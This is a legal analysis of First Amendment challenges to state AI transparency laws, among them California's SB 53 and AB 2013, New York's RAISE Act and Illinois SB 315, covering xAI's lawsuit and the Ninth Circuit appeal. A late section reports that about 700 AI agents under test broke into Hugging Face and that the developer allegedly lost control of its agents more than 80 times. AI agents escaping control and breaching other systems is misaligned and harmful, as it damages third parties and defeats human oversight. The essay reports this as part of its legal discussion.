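In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, listed arguments the federal government might use. One, which the firm did not endorse, was that the RAISE Act compels speech by making developers adopt "specific 'ideological' safety standards" set by a state.

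The argument seems to have three steps:

1. New York sets standards for AI safety.
2. Those standards express an ideology.
3. A developer that has to publish a safety framework has to adopt them.

After the alert appeared, lawmakers amended the act in a way that weakened the argument. The final text requires a developer to describe how it handles "national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices", none of which New York writes. It sets no required level of safety, so a developer could publish a framework that most safety researchers would consider inadequate and still meet the duty to publish one.

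The argument would be stronger if it focused on the definition of catastrophic risk. New York requires companies to write about models that evade control, which arguably makes them treat a disputed possibility as a serious one. This resembles xAI's objection to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, but even if loss of control is an uncertain danger, that alone doesn't make it an ideology. Colorado's exemption for efforts to increase diversity, by contrast, favoured one side of a political dispute. Akerman thinks the narrow definition in the Illinois bill largely avoids that problem, and New York's definition is almost identical.

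Akerman instead describes SB 315 as "loosely analogous to federal securities laws", because the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge which models are good or bad. Companies that sell shares to the public have long had to describe the risks to their business, and those descriptions contain a lot of judgement.

The analogy supports disclosure in the company's own words better than disclosure in general. The D.C. Circuit struck down part of a securities rule in 2014 because it made companies state that certain products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court reaffirmed its decision in 2015. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prescribe no such label. However, securities disclosures inform investors deciding whether to buy shares, while safety disclosures are largely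 for people who may never buy anything from the company. Akerman also compares SB 315 with the law in *X Corp.* without discussing the child safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which are a closer match for risk assessments.

Illinois has since gone further than California and New York. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and KPMG (2026) reports that it became law in the middle of the year. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors each year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. TechNet objected on policy grounds that the bill would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards. That objection could become a compelled speech argument, since a developer would have to publish someone else's opinion of its conduct. The California and New York laws don't raise this issue because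 neither now requires an audit.

Some support for these laws comes from people who do not favour heavy regulation. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a policy judgement, but a state could use it to argue that it chose a lighter measure than a ban. An earlier post from the same institute favoured a narrow reading of Zauderer, which would make such laws harder to defend. The two positions are compatible, because a law can be sensible policy and still be unconstitutional.

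### The drafting advice

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements in public disclosures, to connect those disclosures to AI products where possible, and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly follow the advice to **ask for facts**. The release date, the involvement of outside evaluators and test scores are facts, but a risk assessment and the justification for changing a framework are partly judgements. Sokhansanj and Arnold's example of a disclosure that is hard to defend is an assessment of possible bias, which resembles an assessment of catastrophic risk. Requiring only test names, scores and thresholds would have been safer in court but less informative, because readers often need the developer's interpretation to know whether a score is alarming.

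The **connection to products** is clear in the transparency reports, which developers publish when they release a model. It is weaker in the framework and absent from the summaries of internal use, although developers do not have to publish those summaries. The legislature's findings add little support, since they mention protecting consumers once and otherwise refer mainly to the public, policymakers and the government. Ziosi describes SB 53's aim as producing evidence for future policy. A challenger could use that aim to argue that the speech is not commercial, even though it may be an excellent reason to pass a law.

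Both states did better at avoiding **the government's framing**. Developers set their own thresholds, choose their own mitigations and write in their own words, and they are free to add that they think the danger is remote. But the state chooses the subject, so a company that worries more about mass surveillance than about rogue models still has to write about the catastrophes on the state's list.

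Both laws further ease the duty to publish by allowing redactions, though the public may learn less as a result. A developer may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a different constitutional claim, that the state has taken a company's trade secrets without paying for them.

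Redactions also help the states against a free speech challenge, because they make the disclosures less burdensome and easier to defend as narrowly drawn. They would not satisfy a company that objects to the message itself, since a developer can redact details of its security system but not a risk assessment it disagrees with having to write. Redactions would also not protect the states if a court adopted the narrow reading of Zauderer that xAI favours, which Sokhansanj warns would call both acts into question.

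## How the predictions compare with events

As of early December 2026, no company or federal agency appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on free speech grounds, so no court has ruled on such a challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold reviewed the legal risks to both laws in June, as did Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* in July, and neither article reports a direct suit. Both warn that a ruling on AB 2013, California's training data law, could also undermine the safety laws.

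New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, which may explain why nobody has sued over it. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a developer that asked a court to suspend it now would have to explain the delay, which makes an injunction harder to get. In the summer of 2026, xAI asked a court to block a Minnesota law on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue if blocking the law was so urgent.

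### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 does not mention the First Amendment. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where companies used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions as well as to high-risk decisions. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged a veto. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls their intervention in a state bill unusual.

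The veto left the argument over whether SB 1047 was constitutional where it was, and no judge will now settle it.

A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act could still quote Newsom's veto message on SB 1047. Both laws use the same computing threshold as that bill, and the message gave his view that such a threshold misses dangerous models. The quotation would most weaken the defense of either law under strict scrutiny. California would point out that Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

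### xAI's complaint against AB 2013

Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out what AB 2013 requires. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary of its training data covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data. The duty applies to free systems, small developers and releases as far back as January 2022. The statute requires a "high-level" summary but does not specify how much detail that means.

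xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Sokhansanj and Arnold place the suit in the Northern District of California, but the caption on the appeal gives the Central District, case number 2:25-cv-12295. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, also names the Central District and quotes the complaint, which calls AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

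xAI made three constitutional claims. It said that the law compels speech, that it takes the company's trade secrets without payment, and that it is too vague. The free speech claim has four steps:

1. AB 2013 makes xAI publish statements that it would rather not make.
2. The law discriminates by content, because it exempts some systems according to their purpose, and by viewpoint, because California wanted to root out certain kinds of bias.
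3. The lenient Zauderer test does not apply, because it covers only disclosures that prevent deception, or at most speech that proposes a sale.
4. A court must therefore apply strict scrutiny, and AB 2013 fails it.

Sokhansanj examined these steps in January 2026 and found the second one weak. The statute exempts security, aircraft and defence systems, which does not obviously favour one opinion over another, and it does not require anyone to report on bias. The third step was more serious because the Supreme Court has never fully settled how broadly Zauderer applies. Sokhansanj expected the claims to face "significant hurdles" and thought xAI was aiming for the appeals courts, or even the Supreme Court, which could change the law in ways a trial judge could not.

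OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. OpenAI's summary is especially general. It groups the data for all the company's systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI is challenging the law but has also complied with it by posting a disclosure that names broad categories.

These documents weaken xAI's trade secret claim more than its free speech claim. If the Attorney General accepts a summary as general as OpenAI's, xAI has to explain why its own would reveal anything valuable. A company that objects to speaking at all can still argue that its competitors' willingness to speak is irrelevant. But the short summaries help California show that the burden is small, which matters under both Zauderer and Central Hudson.

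### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He reasoned that a duty to make public statements faces strict scrutiny unless the statements are commercial speech, and that the summaries AB 2013 requires probably are commercial speech. People can use the summaries to compare AI models on the market, which in his view ties them to an "actual or potential" transaction.

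xAI had tried to prevent that conclusion by arguing that the law was really about bias. Its evidence came from a state Senate analysis of the bill. Bernal noted that the passage reported a supporter's testimony, and that neither the statute nor any legislator had said the same. The reply suggests a practical lesson for SB 53, whose committee analyses are also full of other people's arguments. A challenger who wants to prove a hidden purpose will need more than a quotation from an advocate's letter.

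Bernal seemed inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter Central Hudson test because he thought the case was too far from the misleading advertisements in *Zauderer*. Under that test, a court considers whether a law demands more than necessary, and he decided that it was too early to say. He therefore denied the injunction without finding that AB 2013 is constitutional, and warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

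The warning is less contradictory than it sounds, because xAI had to show that it would probably win, and a plaintiff can have a real chance of winning without meeting that standard. The trade secret claim failed at this stage for a similar reason. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), a case page with later coverage, reports that xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets.

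Sokhansanj's January forecast was correct but incomplete. The ruling also gave some support to xAI's narrower reading of Zauderer, and judges who follow it will expect more evidence from a state even when all the required information is factual.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the trial court case in the meantime. The company filed its opening brief on 14 May 2026. It again asked for strict scrutiny, and in a reply on 4 September it added that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect for their own models. This is a point about trade secrets, but it also helps the speech claim, because a disclosure that reveals valuable information is more burdensome than one that repeats what everybody knows.

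California answered on 15 July. The state argued in its brief that the summaries help consumers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also claimed "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Its lawyers said that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

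California takes a slight risk in arguing that people can use the summaries to judge where a model's biases and limitations might come from. Bernal had rejected xAI's theory that the law was about bias, and xAI could now say that California has come close to admitting that it was. The state's best reply is that "bias" has an ordinary technical meaning. A medical tool trained mostly on data from men may work badly for women, and a hospital could want to know that for reasons unrelated to politics.

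Two groups filed briefs on California's side on 22 July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, wrote on behalf of itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compares the summaries to an ingredient label. Its main legal argument answers xAI's claim that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction:

1. Courts developed that definition for advertisements, which companies publish voluntarily because they want to sell something.
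2. A company that files a required report does so because the law tells it to, so the definition does not fit.
3. The Ninth Circuit has therefore treated required statements as commercial if they communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction, even when they are "not a clear fit" with the usual definition.
4. Facts about a product's inputs, such as an ingredient list, belong in that category.

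LASST's third step relies on *Stolfi*, a 2025 ruling on an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on their prices. *Stolfi* could matter even more for SB 53 than for AB 2013, because many of SB 53's reports go to the state. The main Ninth Circuit precedent against such reports is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which concerned reports on the risks of online services to children. A state could argue that an AI developer's confidential report is more like a drug company's price report than like the reports in *Bonta*. The comparison works for a report on the facts of an incident but less well for a forecast of what a model might do. *Stolfi* was also not fully settled, because a request for a stay was pending when LASST filed.

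The other brief came from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free speech organisation. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed standard of review for laws that help accurate information about commercial products to circulate, because the companies that build AI systems also control what the public can learn about them. Stephany Kim of the Knight Institute said these companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". Some free speech advocates therefore see disclosure laws as a benefit to readers and listeners. The same concern for the audience leads Volokh and Barthold to oppose limits on what a model may say. The two positions are compatible, because a person can want to hear a chatbot's answers and also want to know how the company made the chatbot.

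The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Judges often put hard questions to the side they end up supporting, so her question is little evidence of the result. But it is the right question to ask about the safety laws, and the same court raised it in *X Corp.* If California answers that it can demand facts about a product that people can buy or use, AB 2013 fits comfortably within that limit, but SB 53's rules on models that a company uses only internally do not.

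As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force.

### What AB 2013 can show about safety frameworks

AB 2013 is easier to defend than SB 53 in the respects that matter most to a compelled speech claim. It requires developers to disclose what went into a product, while SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it will do about it and how it handles models that never go on sale. A win for California over training data would therefore not settle whether the harder parts of SB 53 are constitutional. A broad win for xAI would be much more informative, because if a plain description of a product's ingredients faces strict scrutiny, a description of its risks almost certainly does too.

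Transformer also reports that a strict reading of the First Amendment could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, whether or not it concerns AI, while a win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less. The table extends this to the possible rulings. Its right-hand column is an inference from the differences between the statutes.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
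|---|---|---|
| The summaries are not commercial speech | Probably suspended | Frameworks and risk summaries are in serious trouble |
| Commercial speech, under Central Hudson | Depends on the evidence and the detail required | States must show that safety documents are commercial too, and that they need this much detail |
| Commercial speech, under Zauderer | Probably survives | Basic facts and test results are safer; judgements of risk remain open |
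| Too vague, or a taking of trade secrets | Suspended | Limited, since the wording differs and both laws allow redactions |

AB 2013 is harder to defend than SB 53. It applies to models that companies released before the law existed, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen a takings claim. It also covers small developers and lacks SB 53's express permission to redact trade secrets. A court could rule against AB 2013 because of those features without casting doubt on SB 53. The Ninth Circuit's decision also will not bind judges in New York.

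The section on burden in LASST's brief cites documents that AI companies already publish, including xAI's own "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The framework is dated 30 December 2025, the day after xAI sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect. This is slight evidence that xAI objected less to publishing a safety framework than to publishing a list of its data sources. That may be because the list could help its competitors, or because SB 53 let it choose its own words.

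### The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling

A ruling on California's climate disclosure laws may be a better guide to SB 53's prospects than anything in xAI's case so far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had challenged two of these laws under the First Amendment. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing to reduce them. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes a January argument about whether the laws compel speech and whether the disclosures are commercial, factual and uncontroversial.

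The Ninth Circuit decided the case on 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state may require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

The result fits the pattern Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested in June. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate its indirect emissions because they come largely from suppliers and customers. Reporting on future risk takes even more judgement. SB 261 also resembles SB 53's framework in structure, because both require a company to identify a risk and explain how it manages that risk.

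California could still distinguish SB 53 from SB 261, because SB 53 covers risks from a company's own product, whereas SB 261 covers risks to a company from the weather and the economy. Unlike bioweapons, climate policy also divides the political parties. A challenger would answer that a forecast of catastrophe is even harder to verify than a forecast of financial loss, because no AI catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes has occurred. The climate ruling makes the summaries of risk assessments look more vulnerable than they did in the summer. It poses much less of a threat to the disclosure of release dates, evaluators' names and test scores in a transparency report.

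### Colorado and the federal task force

xAI opened a second front on 9 April 2026, when it sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. Because Colorado repealed the disputed provisions in May, before they had taken effect, the suit produced no precedent on whether xAI's viewpoint argument works.

The federal government has threatened state AI laws more directly. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, on grounds that could include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act could fit that description.

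The task force does not appear to have sued over either law. A free speech claim would be awkward for the federal government to bring in its own name, because the speech at issue belongs to the companies. The government could more easily support a developer's suit. The other grounds in the order don't have this problem, so a federal challenge to SB 53 might never reach the First Amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the government might use an argument about "ideological" safety standards against New York, but that remains hypothetical.

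### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, although it seemed like something a law on frontier AI should cover. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

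OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The duty would cover conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI once opposed SB 53, and its change of position makes it unlikely to challenge the act in court. The request also gives challengers an argument, because a law that misses the most prominent incident of its first year is harder to present as closely fitted to its purpose.

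Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because the state had already placed the incident below the threshold. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the unlawful practices, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That penalty is far below SB 53's cap of $1 million.

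Xinhua's report mentions no free speech defence, but it appeared the day after the filing, before OpenAI had to answer. Such a defence would fail against much of the complaint, because the state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a badly secured environment and failing to watch them. The agents did the damage by breaking into computers, and the defenders' claim that SB 1047 regulated conduct rather than speech was strongest for this kind of harm.

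The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI could argue in its defence that its statements about safety were part of a public debate rather than advertising. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which also arose under the Unfair Competition Law, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its overseas factories was commercial speech, even though the company had made some of the statements in letters to newspapers and university presidents. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed the appeal without deciding the question, so the ruling remains precedent for the state court in San Francisco that will hear the case against OpenAI. It would also help California defend SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk.

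One allegation in the complaint could matter in a compelled speech case. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the state proves this, it will have the kind of evidence California lacked when it defended its clinic notices in *NIFLA*. That evidence could show a court what the public does not learn when companies decide what to disclose.

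### Predictions and results

No prediction in the table has clearly failed, but that is weak evidence of foresight. Most of the forecasts from 2024 were about limits on release that never became law. Most of the predictions that events have supported came later, from lawyers who could already read xAI's complaint. In Transformer's article, Ben Rashkovich of LASST and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, both expected California to win the appeal. Both of their groups signed LASST's brief. MacKenzie called xAI's chances "probably pretty low" but compared the case to an existential risk, because a loss for California would do so much damage.

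Several of the predictions are conditional, and the table includes their conditions. No court has yet narrowed Zauderer, but that does not make a prediction about what would follow from such a ruling wrong.

| Author and date | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, undated | SB 1047 would lead to a First Amendment lawsuit | Newsom vetoed the bill on policy grounds | Untested |
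| Rinehart, 2024 | SB 1047 was "probably illegal" | Veto | Untested |
| Salib and colleagues, June 2024 | SB 1047 would survive intermediate scrutiny | Veto; in 2026 *Chiles* made it harder for states to get that test | Untested |
| Paradis, July 2024 | Laws on the size, development or release of language models warrant strict scrutiny | No ruling on such a law | Untested |
| Goldman, 2024 | *NetChoice v. Bonta* would help to defeat other laws on risk assessments, including AI laws | The Ninth Circuit blocked climate-risk reports in November 2026; no ruling on AI risk assessments | Untested for AI |
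| Mark and Scher, September 2025 | If a law required approval before release, narrow safety tests might survive | No such law in force; the MONITOR Act is only a proposal | Untested |
| Sokhansanj, January 2026 | xAI's claims would face significant hurdles | Bernal denied an injunction in March; appeal pending | Borne out so far |
| Sokhansanj, January 2026 | If courts narrowed Zauderer as xAI asked, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be in doubt | Bernal avoided Zauderer but still applied a test for commercial speech | Untested |
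| Akerman, June 2026 | A court could apply Zauderer to the disclosures in the Illinois bill | The bill became law; no ruling | Untested |
| Sokhansanj and Arnold, June 2026 | Duties to disclose facts would be easier to defend than duties to make judgements | The Ninth Circuit allowed reports of direct emissions and blocked reports of climate risk | Borne out so far, outside AI |
| Rashkovich and MacKenzie, July 2026 | California would probably win the AB 2013 appeal | Argument on 18 November; no decision by 28 November | Untested |
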